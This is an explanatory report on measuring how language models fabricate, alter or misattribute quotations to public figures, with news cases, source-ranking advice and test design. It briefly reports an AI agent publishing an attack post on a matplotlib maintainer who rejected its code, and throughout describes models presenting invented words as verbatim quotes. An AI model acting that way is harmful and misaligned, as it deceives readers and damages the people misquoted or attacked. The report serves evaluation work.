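# Measuring how language models fabricate or misattribute quotations to real public figures

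## What counts as a quotation error and how such errors reach readers

A large language model is a computer program that produces text. Products built on such models, including OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude, answer questions in ordinary prose, and people use them to find out what a politician said in a speech or what a scientist wrote in a book. Sometimes the answers put quotation marks around words the person never said, change the person's words, or credit them to somebody else. Reporters and authors have copied such quotations into newspapers and books. To measure how often models make these errors, researchers first have to define them. Throughout, *speaker* means the person credited with the words, whether spoken or written.

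### How a language model produces text

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a stretch of text, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. The program picks one, usually a likely one, adds it to the text, and repeats the computation on the slightly longer text. The probability of a whole passage $w_1, \dots, w_n$ is the product of these steps:

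$$P(w_1,\dots,w_n)=\prod_{t=1}^{n}P(w_t\mid w_1,\dots,w_{t-1})$$

No term in the formula stands for whether the passage is true.

The probabilities come from training. Developers collect a large body of text, called the training data, which includes web pages, books, news articles and transcripts. They run the model over this text and adjust its internal numbers slightly at each step so that the token that really came next gets a higher probability. Further training turns this predictor into an assistant that follows instructions. The finished model contains numbers that capture patterns in the text, rather than documents it can look up. If a passage occurred very often in the training data, these patterns can be strong enough to reproduce it word for word, so the model may well get a famous line from an inaugural address exactly right. It probably won't reproduce a remark from a committee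 hearing that appeared on only two web pages, although it may produce something on the right subject and in roughly the right style.

A model is *answering from memory* when it relies only on its training. Many products now add retrieval, in which software searches the web or a database and adds the text of the documents it finds to the model's input, next to the user's question. *Retrieval grounding* means giving the model these documents and requiring it to base its answer on them. This helps with quotations because the right words are now in the input, and the model is likely to copy them. But the model still generates its answer, including the quotation marks, one token at a time. The system doesn't compare the quoted words with their supposed source unless the developer has built a separate check.

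Fluent output can be false. After the words "As Marie Curie wrote" and an opening quotation mark, a language model is likely to produce a sentence that sounds like Curie, but very few of the sentences that sound like her are hers. False output of this kind is usually called "hallucination". Reproducing exact wording is also harder than it looks, because a single wrong word makes a quotation a misquotation, though it would usually leave a paraphrase fair. If a model got each word right 99% of the time, independently of the others, it would reproduce a 25-word quotation perfectly in about 78% of attempts ($0.99^{25}\approx 0.78$). This is only an illustration, since real errors are not independent.

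### Four kinds of error

In June and July 2025, participants from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries evaluated more than 3,000 answers to questions about the news from four assistants: ChatGPT, Gemini, Microsoft's Copilot and Perplexity. They found a significant problem, not necessarily with a quotation, in 45% of the answers. The BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, then catalogued the failures, with examples, in the *News Integrity in AI Assistants Toolkit* (2025). Four of its entries concern direct quotations. The companies have since changed their products, so the examples illustrate each type of error but may not show how any assistant behaves today.

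A *fabricated quotation* is wording presented as verbatim that matches nothing on record from the speaker. The German broadcaster ZDF asked Gemini whether Viktor Orbán, Hungary's prime minister at the time, was a dictator. Gemini answered in German that Orbán "is described as" "Putin's bridgehead in the EU". It did not attribute the phrase to Orbán himself. The source Gemini cited does not contain the phrase, and the BBC and the EBU conclude that it "appears to be fabricated". Their caution is justified because the phrase's absence from the cited source proves only that the citation is wrong. "Bridgehead" is a natural enough metaphor that another commentator may have used it. To show that a quotation is fabricated, a checker has to search beyond the cited source.

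An *altered quotation* only partly matches what the speaker said. Radio-Canada, the French-language public broadcaster, asked ChatGPT whether Donald Trump was starting a trade war. The answer quoted Justin Trudeau, then Canada's prime minister, as using the words "stupid trade war". He had actually said, "It's a very stupid thing to do." Radio-Canada's evaluator suggested that the error probably came from several news reports that Trudeau had denounced a "stupid" trade war. Those reports were accurate because they put only "stupid" in quotation marks, whereas ChatGPT quoted the whole phrase. Since "stupid" is the only word the two versions share, a strict grader might have called the quotation fabricated. The evaluators treated it as altered because they could identify a real remark behind it. Graders have to decide how much overlap makes a quotation altered rather than fabricated.

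A *misattributed quotation* consists of real words credited to the wrong speaker. When the Lithuanian broadcaster LRT asked about the minerals deal between Ukraine and the United States, ChatGPT said Volodymyr Zelensky had called the deal "balanced and fair". The speaker was Yulia Svyrydenko, then Ukraine's economy minister, and the article ChatGPT cited named her correctly. The BBC and the EBU use a slightly broader category, "inaccurate or misleading speaker attribution", which also includes quotations with a misleading description of the speaker. For instance, one Perplexity answer quoted a "commentator" without mentioning that the commentator was a cousin of the US vice president, JD Vance.

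The fourth entry covers verbatim words without quotation marks. An evaluator at NPR, the American public radio network, complained that Perplexity's answer about why Zelensky does not wear suits failed to distinguish direct quotes from paraphrases, which the evaluator called misleading and possibly plagiarism. The toolkit reproduces the complaint but not the sentences at fault, so this example is the least detailed of the four. This error differs from the others because every word can be accurate and the reader still can't tell whose words they are. The reverse error, a summary placed inside quotation marks, has no entry of its own. Under these definitions it counts as fabricated or altered, depending on how much of the speaker's real wording survives. The New York Times misquoted the leader of Canada's opposition this way in 2026.

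### What quotation marks promise

Under the standard in the *News Integrity in AI Assistants Toolkit*, a good quotation reproduces the exact words in the same order and attributes them to the right person. The BBC and EBU write that a verbatim quote "implies a much higher expectation of exactitude than simple paraphrasing". Verbatim quotes also carry legal risk.

The expectation is higher for quotations because readers take the words inside quotation marks to be exactly what the speaker said. With a paraphrase, they know the wording is the writer's and judge it by whether it gets the gist right. Readers also draw conclusions from a quotation's wording, such as how angry or sure the speaker was, or whether a politician chose an insult or avoided one. Opponents can hold the speaker to that wording, too.

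A quotation can fairly represent someone's views and still be false. In an early example from January 2023, a website called The Enlightened Mindset published an apparently machine-written article on whether a robot played Hagrid in the Harry Potter films. The article quoted Reuben Binns, "professor of Artificial Intelligence at the University of Cambridge", on the inability of robots to feel emotions. Binns is a real researcher, but he was at Oxford and had a different title. He told the technology site Futurism that he had never said it, but also that "I think I kind of agree with it". Evaluators therefore can't judge a quotation by whether it sounds like the speaker or whether the speaker would endorse it. They have to check whether the words are in the *primary record*, meaning the recording, official transcript, letter, book or paper in which they first appeared.

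### From the chatbot to the printed page

*AI journalism mistakes* (Tobitt, 2026) is a running list, kept for the trade publication Press Gazette, of the main cases in which the use of AI in journalism has gone wrong. Such a list shows that false quotations get into print, but it can't be used to calculate an error rate, because nobody knows how many quotations reporters have taken from AI tools, how many of those were correct, or how many false ones no reader has noticed. The known cases are also a skewed sample, since they tend to involve a prominent outlet and a speaker or reader who complained.

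For one of the cases on Tobitt's list, there is an unusually clear account of what a reporter asked a tool to do and what it produced. On 14 April 2026, the New York Times published an article about Mark Carney, Canada's prime minister, securing a majority government. Some Conservative members of parliament had joined Carney's Liberals, and Matina Stevis-Gridneff, the paper's Canada bureau chief, quoted the Conservative leader, Pierre Poilievre. He had supposedly said in a March speech that "if these turncoats have any shred of integrity left," they should resign their seats and run in by-elections. *The New York Times Published an A.I.-Fabricated Quote Attributed to Pierre Poilievre* reports that the quotation also appeared in print, on page A7.

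A reader named Iris seems to have caught the error. According to *The New York Times Got Caught Using AI Hallucinations in Its Reporting* (Cyca, 2026), Iris replied to the reporter's post on the social network Bluesky the day after publication, saying they had looked up Poilievre's March speeches and could not find the remark. The correction came on 1 May, more than two weeks later, a delay that a spokesperson attributed to the reporter not using Bluesky regularly. The spokesperson also said that the reporter had used AI to find Poilievre's most recent public remarks, and that the tool had returned links to a video of a speech along with a summary that looked like transcribed quotations from it. The newspaper would not name the tool.

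Willison (2026), a software developer who blogs about language models, reprinted the editors' note, which describes the remark as an "A.I.-generated summary of his views" that the tool had rendered as a quotation. The editors add that the reporter should have checked it. They replaced it with something Poilievre did say in an April speech, that when members break their word and switch parties, "constituents should be able to petition to throw them out". The false quotation had him demanding that particular people resign at once, when he had proposed giving voters a new power. The editors also state that Poilievre did not use the word "turncoats" in the April speech. This leaves open whether he used it in other speeches, but the paper's own account of where the words came from is stronger evidence than any search. The tool also supplied a link to the video, so the reporter could have checked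 the primary record, but the false transcript next to the link made checking look unnecessary.

Scott Shambaugh, an engineer, discovered that a news article had misquoted him. He is a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a popular library for drawing charts in the programming language Python. In February 2026 he rejected a code contribution from an AI agent, a program that uses a language model to take actions by itself, and the agent published a post attacking him. On 13 February the technology site Ars Technica ran an article about the affair, with quotations attributed to Shambaugh's blog. One of them began "AI agents can research individuals, generate personalized narratives". Shambaugh replied in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* that the quotations "never existed". Ars Technica withdrew the article and confirmed in its *Editor's Note* (2026) that it contained "fabricated quotations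 generated by an AI tool". Futurism's *Ars Technica Fires Reporter After AI Controversy Involving Fabricated Quotes* (2026) reports that the site later dismissed its senior AI reporter, Benj Edwards, over his role.

The request made to the tool is less certain here than in the Poilievre case. Shambaugh had set up his blog to block AI programs. He guesses that somebody asked ChatGPT or a similar product either to fetch quotations from the blog or to write the whole article, and that the tool, unable to open the page, generated plausible quotations instead. That fits how these systems work, because a model can still continue the text when retrieval returns nothing, and a request for quotations makes quotations a likely continuation. The editors' note is consistent with his guess but doesn't establish it. Shambaugh was more worried that other programs searching the web for information about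 him could now find the invented quotations in a major news outlet.

The largest known case in a single writer's work is that of Peter Vandermeersch. He had edited NRC, a leading Dutch newspaper, for nine years and had run the Irish division of the publisher Mediahuis before becoming its fellow for journalism and society. In October 2025 he started a newsletter that covered, among other topics, the value of journalism in times of AI. One post discussed Journalism 2050, an issue of the Columbia Journalism Review (CJR), and quoted eight commentators, academics and journalists. None of them appeared anywhere in the issue, according to CJR's *Did I Really Say That?* (2026), whose author was one of the eight. Menno van den Bos, a Dutch freelancer, suspected that AI had written parts of the post. He went through the rest of the newsletter and found AI-generated or otherwise fabricated quotations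 in 15 of its 53 posts.

NRC published its findings in March 2026. *Senior European journalist suspended for publishing AI-generated quotes* (Desmarais, 2026) reports that the newspaper's investigation counted dozens of false quotations. NRC looked for the quotations in the articles and studies that Vandermeersch had named as his sources. It also asked the people quoted, seven of whom confirmed that they had never made the statements. Fifteen of the 53 posts (28%) contained at least one false quotation. That share depends on how often Vandermeersch used the tools and how often he checked their output, so it can't be turned into a figure for how often ChatGPT misquotes people.

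Vandermeersch admitted the fault in a post titled *I am admitting my mistake*, and he and Mediahuis agreed to suspend his fellowship. He explained that he had used ChatGPT, Perplexity and Google's Notebook to summarise reports and had then written from the summaries, believing they were accurate. He also conceded that he had known for some time that some of the quotations were wrong and had not corrected them.

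His explanation leaves open who added the quotation marks. The Irish Times' *Peter Vandermeersch controversy illustrates AI challenge more vividly than anything he wrote* (2026) asks whether the tools presented invented sentences as direct speech or he turned summaries of people's views into speech himself. *I am admitting my mistake* supports both readings. Vandermeersch writes there that language models "produce irresistible quotes", which suggests the tools did it. He also writes that he should have presented the words as paraphrases, and that "In some cases, it reflected my interpretation of their words", which suggests he did. The CJR writer does not accept the paraphrase explanation, at least for the quotation about "immersive knowledge" attributed to that writer, because there was no original statement to paraphrase. The distinction matters for measuring the models because, if a writer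 puts quotation marks around a model's summary, the model may have summarised badly, but the writer made the quotation error. Researchers can seldom tell the two cases apart from published articles, but they can in a test that saves the model's raw output.

New York Times reporters reviewed sections of Steven Rosenbaum's *The Future of Truth*, a May 2026 book about the effects of artificial intelligence on truth, and found more than half a dozen fake or misattributed quotations. After they asked him about the quotations, Rosenbaum acknowledged "a handful of improperly attributed or synthetic quotes" on 18 May and began his own review. According to the New York Times' *Book on Truth in the Age of AI Contains Quotes Made Up by AI*, he explained that he had used ChatGPT and Claude for research, writing and editing, as the book's acknowledgments disclosed. He did not specify what he had asked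 them for, so individual quotations can't be matched to a tool or a request.

The errors are more varied than in the other cases. The book attributes a passage beginning "The most sophisticated AI language model is like a mirror" to the technology journalist Kara Swisher, who told the reporters that she "never said that". It also contains an altered quotation from Lee McIntyre, a philosopher of science at Boston University. The quotation starts with his own words, "a form of ideological supremacy", but continues with words he does not recognise, about displacing truth "as a societal value".

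A quotation from Meredith Broussard of New York University is harder to place in the four categories. Rosenbaum's book correctly credits the words to her but cites her book *Artificial Unintelligence*, when she actually said them in a 2023 radio interview. The BBC and the EBU would treat this as a sourcing error, since they have a separate entry for sources that do not contain what someone cites them for. A checker who searched only *Artificial Unintelligence* would not find the quotation and would wrongly record it as fabricated.

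The speakers also differed on how badly the false quotations misrepresented their views. McIntyre found the ideas in all the passages the reporters showed him compatible with his work. "One might say that about my work," he wrote, "without the quotation marks, and I think it would be OK." But Lisa Feldman Barrett, a psychologist at Northeastern University, said that two passages Rosenbaum attributed to her book *How Emotions Are Made* "don't appear in the book and they are also wrong". One starts "Emotions aren't just reactions to truth". That contradicts her theory, in which emotions are not reactions at all and a signal is not emotional until a brain gives it that meaning.

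Their denials also differ in strength as evidence. Barrett's concerns a single book, and anyone with a copy can confirm it. Swisher's covers everything she has said or written over a long career in journalism. McIntyre qualified his with "to my knowledge" when he said he had never used the phrase.

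## Establishing what the person actually said

A speaker can expose a false quotation by denying it, but a test of a language model may use thousands of quotations, many from people who are dead. Testers therefore have to build an answer key from records. Published tests of how models handle quotations, such as AttriBench and QUILL, depend on accurate keys, because a tester with a wrong key will mark a correct answer as an error.

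### From quotation to label

A checker starts with the exact words, the credited speaker and any date or occasion that comes with them. The work then has four steps:

1. Search for short, distinctive phrases from the quotation, because a search for the whole sentence fails if a single word is different. Search without the speaker's name too, since the words may turn up under someone else's.
2. Open the earliest and most direct record, and read enough of it to see who is talking and whether that person is quoting somebody.
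3. Assign a label.
4. Note the record that supports the label. If there is none, note which collections the search covered, and when.

A quotation is *genuine* if a primary record shows that the speaker said or wrote those words. It is *altered* if the record has somewhat different wording, and *misattributed* if primary records show only someone else saying or writing it. It is *apocryphal* if people have widely repeated it under the speaker's name but nobody has found an original source. Everything else is *not found*. Most quotations that a model invents get this label because nobody has repeated them, but so do real remarks from obscure occasions.

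For some quotations, a good answer key records both whether the person said the words and who said them first. Geary's *What is Churchillian Drift?* gives "A house divided against itself cannot stand" as an example of a saying that came to be credited to someone more famous, in this case Abraham Lincoln. Lincoln did say it, in an 1858 speech, but he was echoing the Gospel of Mark. Attributing the quotation to him is therefore correct unless the question is who said it first.

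### Ranking the evidence

The order below suits spoken words. For something the speaker wrote, the manuscript or first publication comes at the top.

| Rank | Evidence | Main weaknesses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Full recording | Unclear sound; possible editing or fakery; none exists for older speakers |
| 2 | Official transcript | Staff tidy the wording, and speakers may revise it |
| 3 | First publication by the speaker | A printed speech may differ from the one delivered; editions differ |
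| 4 | Contemporary report | The reporter may have misheard, condensed or invented |
| 5 | Later report | Faulty memory; copying of earlier errors |
| 6 | Quotation aggregator | Often no source at all |

A recording usually settles the wording, provided the checker listens to it. Automatic captions help to find the right minute of a long video, but they are weaker evidence because speech-recognition software gets words wrong, especially names, and often runs several voices together without labelling the speakers. A short clip can also make a politician who is mocking an opponent's position appear to be stating it. Written excerpts can mislead in the same way, since a novelist may have written a sentence for a character whose opinions the novelist doesn't share.

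Many projects will check politicians' quotations against official transcripts, which are free, searchable and labelled by speaker, but not exact. Hansard, the official report of debates in the British Parliament, describes itself as "substantially verbatim", with repetitions and obvious mistakes removed. Coventry University's *More modern method needed to record parliamentary debate, research suggests* (2018) reports that two Coventry researchers compared Hansard's reports of Prime Minister's Questions with the audio and found imprecise transcriptions, changes to words and grammar, and many missing interruptions. A model that reproduced the broadcast perfectly could therefore fail a word-for-word comparison with Hansard. If a quotation differs only slightly from the transcript, the tester should check the recording before calling the quotation altered.

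Larger changes are rare. *Unfit for Hansard?* (Feldman, 2025) describes a heckle in 2008 that Hansard credited to the wrong member of parliament. The Speaker, who presides over the House of Commons, then had it removed altogether. In 1966 the Chancellor of the Exchequer struck out some of his own words, a possible slur on farmers, and the reporters accepted the edit. The Speaker overruled them and had the passage restored in the bound volume. Anyone who checked only the earlier text would have concluded that the Chancellor never said it.

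A lower-ranked source sometimes contains words that are missing from a higher-ranked one. In a 1944 debate, reported in Hansard's *House of Commons Official Report*, a member recalled that Sir Thomas Moore had once declared himself a democrat "from his top to his bottom". The phrase had since disappeared from Hansard, so the member's recollection became the evidence for it.

Older volumes need more care still. Parliament's own reporters have produced Hansard only since 1909. Alexander (2023), in *Speech in the British Hansard*, explains that William Cobbett, who started the series in 1804, employed no reporters and compiled the debates from newspapers, with corrections and speech texts that members sent him. Before that, some reports were pure invention. Arthur Murphy's 1792 essay on Samuel Johnson, the lexicographer, describes a dinner at which a guest praised a speech by Pitt the Elder.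 Johnson replied that he had written it himself in a garret, working from other people's notes on who had spoken and what they had argued. A checker who found the speech in a magazine of the time would have had a contemporary report, and it would have been wrong. (Murphy's story of the dinner is itself a later report.)

The Congressional Record, which covers the United States Congress, prints some remarks that nobody delivered, because members can add material before publication. According to McGill University's library guide *Congressional Record*, a bullet or a different typeface has been supposed to mark such additions since 1978, but the printers have not always followed the rule, and in earlier volumes readers cannot tell additions from speech. These passages are still genuine quotations if the definition of *speaker* includes writers, but a model that introduced one with "she told the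 House" would be wrong. The guide also describes members retracting or substantially changing their remarks with unanimous approval. The House rule in Budget Counsel's *House Rules and Manual* is stricter, allowing only technical, grammatical and typographical corrections to words a member actually spoke.

How closely a transcript follows the spoken words also depends on the type of proceeding. The Parliament of Australia's *Hansard Mission Statement* tells editors to make chamber speeches readable but to report committee witnesses mostly verbatim. Committee evidence there should therefore be a better reference than chamber speeches for checking exact wording.

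Even a perfect transcript is evidence only of what the speaker said. In March 1985 the US Secretary of Agriculture, John Block, told a Senate committee that Winston Churchill had once said Americans could be relied on to do the right thing, but only "after they have tried everything else". The printed hearing is good evidence that Block attributed this remark to Churchill, but almost no evidence that Churchill made it. Software that searches official documents for a name next to a quotation will mistake this kind of secondhand attribution for a record of the named person's own words.

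A translated quotation has no single correct wording. In a letter of December 1926, Albert Einstein wrote in German to the physicist Max Born that he was convinced "der nicht würfelt", roughly "he does not throw dice", where "he" meant "the Old One" from the previous sentence. The familiar English version, "God does not play dice with the universe", has "God" instead of "he" and adds "the universe", but keeps the idea. A tester can use the original as the answer key and accept any faithful translation, or can ask for a named translator's version and grade against that. Grading against whichever English version the tester found first would penalise models for using a different translation.

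### How quotations drift to famous names

The originator of a good line is often "elbowed to one side and replaced by someone more famous", as Nigel Rees, a British writer on quotations, put it in a 2009 Forbes article excerpted in A Way with Words' *Churchillian Drift*. Rees coined the term "Churchillian drift" for this. Richard Langworth, who edits collections of Churchill's authenticated sayings, estimates in Air & Space's *The Illustrious History of Misquoting Winston Churchill* that Churchill may not have originated at least 80 of the famous lines credited to him.

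Garson O'Toole, who runs the website Quote Investigator, has done much of the best work tracing such lines. The name is a pseudonym for a former computer science researcher at Johns Hopkins University. His book *Hemingway Didn't Say That* describes ten ways misattributions arise. One reason for misattribution is that a famous name improves the line. MPR News' *'Hemingway didn't say that' (and neither did Twain or Kafka)* (2017) reports that if a speaker credits a joke to Mark Twain, "people are prepared to laugh at it". Some fakes are deliberate, and the website of Monticello, Thomas Jefferson's home, has a section for spurious Jefferson quotations. But WGBH's *Lincoln Said What?* (2017) concludes that most misattributed quotations "weren't contrived to deceive anyone".

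The line, often credited to Einstein, that insanity means doing the same thing over and over again and expecting different results is a good example of drift. The earliest close match in O'Toole's entry at Quote Investigator (2017) is from the Knoxville News-Sentinel of 11 October 1981, which quoted an unnamed woman at a meeting of Al-Anon, a group that helps the families of alcoholics. A Narcotics Anonymous pamphlet printed a similar sentence that November, and in 1983 the novelist Rita Mae Brown gave the line to a character called Jane Fulton. Einstein's name was attached by November 1990, 35 years after his death, when a Texas district attorney credited him in the Austin American-Statesman. *The Ultimate Quotable Einstein*, a reference work from Princeton University Press, lists the line as misattributed. Under the labels used here, it is better called apocryphal, because the woman may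 well have been repeating a saying and nobody knows who coined it.

Block's line about the Americans has a clearer precursor. In March 1967 the New York Times reported a remark by Abba Eban, the Israeli diplomat and politician, during a visit to Japan: "Men and nations behave wisely when they have exhausted all other resources." He used versions of it for years, always about nations in general. Quote Investigator's *Winston Churchill?* (2012) traces how the line changed. By 1970 a witness at a congressional hearing was applying it to Americans and crediting an unnamed Irishman. In July 1980 a London mining journal reported that the governor of Illinois had quoted it as Churchill's at a coal show in Chicago, fifteen years after Churchill's death. Langworth found the phrase neither in Churchill's writings nor in his colleagues' memoirs. A model that credits Eban's own sentence to Churchill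 is misattributing it, while the American version is apocryphal because its author is unknown.

The dates in such histories are provisional. When O'Toole (2011), in *Churchill quote*, first looked into the line for a mailing list, the earliest credit to Churchill he could find was from January 1986. He later found one more than five years older. He added the Knoxville article to the Einstein entry only in 2019. Grammarphobia (2013), a language blog, had predicted that an earlier source for the insanity line might surface, "perhaps in the addiction-treatment movement", as more publications were digitised. None of these discoveries strengthened the case that Churchill or Einstein said the line credited to him. A tester can therefore be much surer that the insanity line isn't Einstein's than that it began with the woman in Knoxville.

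### Aggregators and ready-made labels

Quotation aggregators rank last because they collect quotations that have drifted. One Quotewise page credits Churchill with the line about the Americans, and another credits almost the same sentence to Eban. Eban is the better candidate, but the wording on his page is about "the American people", while the versions O'Toole documents are about nations. Counting how many sites agree doesn't help, since they copy one another (and language models learn from them too). In *All the “Quotes” Churchill Never Said*, Langworth finds one line credited to Churchill in at least 18 places on the web, but rejects it for lack of any source.

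A named source also has to be opened and checked. The Spanish-language aggregator Citas.in traces the Churchill line to the second volume of his *A History of the English-Speaking Peoples*, which ends in 1688, long before the United States existed. WIST, a more careful collection, gives sources for Eban's line but dates his United Nations speech to 16 June 1967. O'Toole's notes date the speech to 6 June and the Canadian periodical that printed it to 16 June, so WIST seems to have used the periodical's date for the speech.

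Citas.in copied its entry from Wikiquote, Wikipedia's volunteer-edited sister project for quotations. Many Wikiquote pages list disputed and misattributed quotations separately, often with notes on where the words really came from. These lists are useful to testers because ordinary collections contain almost no quotations labelled as false. But the editing is uneven, pages change, and the lists include only lines famous enough for a volunteer to notice. Testers can sensibly treat each entry as a lead, follow its citation to the record, and save the version of the page they used. A few speakers also have specialist collections. Langworth's Churchill collection, for instance, has 4,150 entries with a source for each, plus an appendix of false quotations.

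Quotebank offers scale instead. *Quote Erat Demonstrandum* (2022), which presents a search interface for it, describes 235 million unique quotations from 196 million English-language news articles published between September 2008 and April 2020. For each quotation, a language model called Quobert, not a human, ranked the people in the article by how likely they were to have said it, or returned no speaker if nobody fitted. An attribution can therefore be wrong because either the journalist or the model made a mistake. Quotebank also keeps the text around each quotation, so a checker can read the passage and correct the model's mistakes. It is a good way to find contemporary reports of what politicians said in those years, but it can't show that the reports were accurate, and it doesn't cover later statements, such as a speech from 2024.

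### When the search finds nothing

A failed search does not prove that nobody said the words. How much it does prove depends on two numbers: the share of candidate quotations that are spurious, meaning that the speaker never said them, and the search's recall, which is the share of genuine quotations it finds. Call them $s$ and $r$. If the search never wrongly confirms a spurious quotation, then

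$$P(\text{spurious}\mid\text{not found})=\frac{s}{s+(1-s)(1-r)}$$

Suppose 300 of 1,000 candidate quotations are spurious and the search finds 80% of the genuine ones. It misses 140 of the 700 genuine quotations, so 440 candidates are not found, of which 300, or 68%, are spurious. If recall rises to 95%, the search misses 35 genuine quotations and the spurious share of those not found rises to 90%.

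A tester who counted every quotation not found as fabricated would report a rate of 44% in the first case, when the true rate is 30%. The error is worse for better models. If only 10% of the candidates were spurious and recall stayed at 80%, only 36% of the quotations not found would be spurious, and the rest would be real remarks that the search had missed.

To estimate recall, a tester can run the same search on quotations already known to be genuine, for example from recordings. The sample has to resemble the candidates. Famous lines are easy to find and would inflate the estimate, whereas a remark in a radio interview may not appear in any searchable text. Recall also varies by period, because Parliament scanned most of its pre-2010 debates from printed volumes and warns of errors in the text. With a decent estimate of recall, the tester can correct the overall rate of false quotations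 without knowing which ones are false. If the search finds a share $f$ of all candidates and recall is $r$, the false share is $s = 1 - f/r$. In the example, $f$ is 56% and $r$ is 80%, so $s$ is 30%, which matches the true rate.

Other evidence can make it more likely that the person never said a particular quotation. If a model gives a date and place for the remark, and a complete recording of that event does not contain it, that is much stronger evidence than finding nothing in a general search. The speaker could still have said the words on another day.

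### Judging by ear

Writers may be tempted to fill the gap by judging what sounds right. In Quanta Magazine's *Einstein's Parable of Quantum Insanity*, Frank Wilczek, a Nobel laureate in physics, acknowledges that the insanity line may have been misattributed to Einstein. He credits Einstein anyway, partly because doing so leads to interesting ideas in the essay, and calls the line "undeniably the sort of clever, memorable one-liner that Einstein often tossed off".

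Herbold, Trautsch and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-impersonated debate contributions are more authentic, relevant and coherent than their original*, tested how well the public can judge impersonations of public figures. They took 520 answers that 112 politicians, journalists and other public figures had given on the BBC debate programme Question Time in 2020 and 2021. For each answer, they gave GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model, the audience's question and the first paragraph of the panellist's Wikipedia article, and told it to answer as that person in about 200 words. A representative sample of 948 British adults then rated real and generated answers on five-point scales, without knowing that a model had written some of them.

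Participants rated the generated answers as more authentic than the real ones. The researchers measured the gap with a rank correlation, whose size ranges from 0 (no difference) to 1 (a completely consistent difference). For authenticity, it was 0.55 when participants saw one answer at a time and 0.28 when they saw both side by side. The gaps in relevance and coherence were larger, at about 0.8 or more in both settings.

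When the researchers put a real answer under the name of a different, randomly chosen panellist, participants rated it as less authentic. Participants were therefore judging whether an answer suited the speaker, and the generated answers passed that check. Some generated answers also misrepresented the panellist's views. Participants judged about half of them to differ in content from the real answers. The researchers examined 50 of those pairs and found 13 in which the model had taken a different position, which suggests that it did so in about 13% of all the generated answers.

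The comparison favoured the model in one respect, because the panellists were speaking off the cuff on television. Steffen Herbold, who led the study, told 404 Media in *Scientists Asked AI to Impersonate 112 Public Figures* that the setting was "a bit unfair" and that he had expected the model to do better on coherence. The result is therefore poor evidence that models understand politicians better than politicians do. The unfair setting does little to help a checker who relies on plausibility, because real speech often rambles and invented quotations are usually neat. A short quotation also gives the reader far less evidence than 200 words.

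Software may do better at spotting generated text. *Large Language Models can impersonate politicians and other public figures*, a 2024 preprint by Herbold, Trautsch and colleagues, reported that a language model could tell real answers from impersonated ones with 89% accuracy. But recognising who or what wrote a passage is a different task from finding out whether a person said it, and such a detector might easily miss a misquotation by a human journalist.

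### Asking the speaker

Living speakers can sometimes confirm what they said, and they are very good sources for facts about their own lives. In *MonperrusBench*, Monperrus (2026) asked 29 models for a biography of himself and marked the mistakes from his own knowledge. He calls this kind of certainty "fundamentally unattainable with public figures", for whom testers have to rely on outside sources. But he was checking facts such as where he took his doctorate, and few people remember the exact wording of an interview from ten years ago nearly as well.

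Speakers also have interests, so a politician may deny a damaging remark or happily accept credit for a witty one. In 1966 the Chancellor tried to remove his own words from the record. Even when a speaker is candid, memory and vanity are hard to separate. When Churchill was asked about the joke that his rival Clement Attlee was "a sheep in sheep's clothing", he said it came from a more pointed remark he had once made about someone else. Rees thought a newspaper columnist might have invented the joke in the 1930s, and Langworth lists it among the lines Churchill never said.

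The most useful question to ask a speaker is where the words appeared. If the answer leads to a recording or a page, the checker has a primary record. Otherwise, the answer is still worth noting as testimony, alongside the result of the search.

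## Choosing the people, quotations and prompts

The same model can look reliable or unreliable depending on whose quotations testers choose, how obscure the quotations are, and whether the prompt asks for a quotation.

### Five tasks and the errors they expose

| Task | Example prompt | Errors it exposes | The rate is a share of |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name the speaker | "Who said or wrote this?", then a quotation | Misattributed quotations | Quotations shown |
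| Supply a quotation | "Give me a direct quotation from Angela Merkel about nuclear power" | Fabricated, altered and misattributed quotations | Quotations supplied |
| Respond to a wrong credit | "In which speech did Merkel say this?", then someone else's words | Acceptance of a misattribution | Wrong credits shown |
| Write an article | "Write 600 words on Merkel's energy policy" | All of these, when nobody asked for a quotation | Quotations in the articles |
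| Summarise a supplied text | "Summarise this transcript for a news report" | Altered quotations, swapped speakers, paraphrase in quotation marks | Quotations in the summaries |

A prompt that supplies a quotation and asks only who said it can't test whether a model fabricates quotations. The wording of the prompt also affects what is measured. In *Attribution Bias in Large Language Models*, Berman, Chang and colleagues (2026) built the AttriBench test with some prompts that asked directly for the author and others that asked only for the quotation's context, which shows whether a model names the author without being asked. Columbia Journalism Review's *We Compared Eight AI Search Engines. They're All Bad at Citing News* covers a related task, in which search tools had to identify the article an excerpt came from, so a wrong answer doesn't necessarily mean the tool would misidentify the speaker.

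When the model supplies the quotation, it can repeat the speaker's most famous line, so narrow topics make a harder test. *QUILL* (2024), which tests how models work quotations into a text, scores separately whether each quotation is real and whether it matches the author named in the text. The separate scores let a tester tell an invented quotation from a real one by somebody else.

Prompts that credit a quotation to the wrong person need a control, because a model that rejected every credit would get a perfect score on them. *Authority, Truth, and Citation Bias* (Khurana, RN and Kumar, 2026) paired both true and false factual claims with both real and invented citations. Invented citations raised the error rate on true claims in all seven models tested, by 3 to 22 percentage points. Testing only false claims would have missed this effect. The equivalent for quotations is to show each genuine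 quotation once with the right speaker and once with a wrong one.

Testers can also ask about invented quotations. Euronews (2025) describes a test that asked chatbots whether Igor Grosu, the leader of Moldova's parliament, had likened Moldovans to a "flock of sheep". Six chatbots repeated this as fact, although the claim came from a fake news report with AI-generated audio. Several of them linked to a network of Russian propaganda sites, so the test measured which sources they used as well as whether they accepted a false premise.

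When a prompt asks for an article, the number of quotations can differ between models. In *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026), ten models given identical prompts produced between 3,293 and 9,117 academic citations each. Suppose one model writes 100 articles containing 50 quotations in total, 5 of them false, and another writes 100 articles containing 300, 15 of them false. The second model has half the error rate per quotation (5% against 10%) but gives readers three times as many false quotations. Testers should report both the percentage of quotations that are false and the number of false quotations per article.

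Utrecht University's *Most leading chatbots routinely exaggerate science findings* reports that Uwe Peters and Benjamin Chin-Yee analysed almost 5,000 summaries that ten models wrote of scientific texts, and found inaccurate conclusions in up to 73% of cases. That figure can't be used as a misquotation rate, because it covers exaggerated findings, and a summary can exaggerate a finding without misquoting anybody. A test of quotations needs source texts with several speakers, such as committee hearings, because a model can't swap speakers in a text that has only one.

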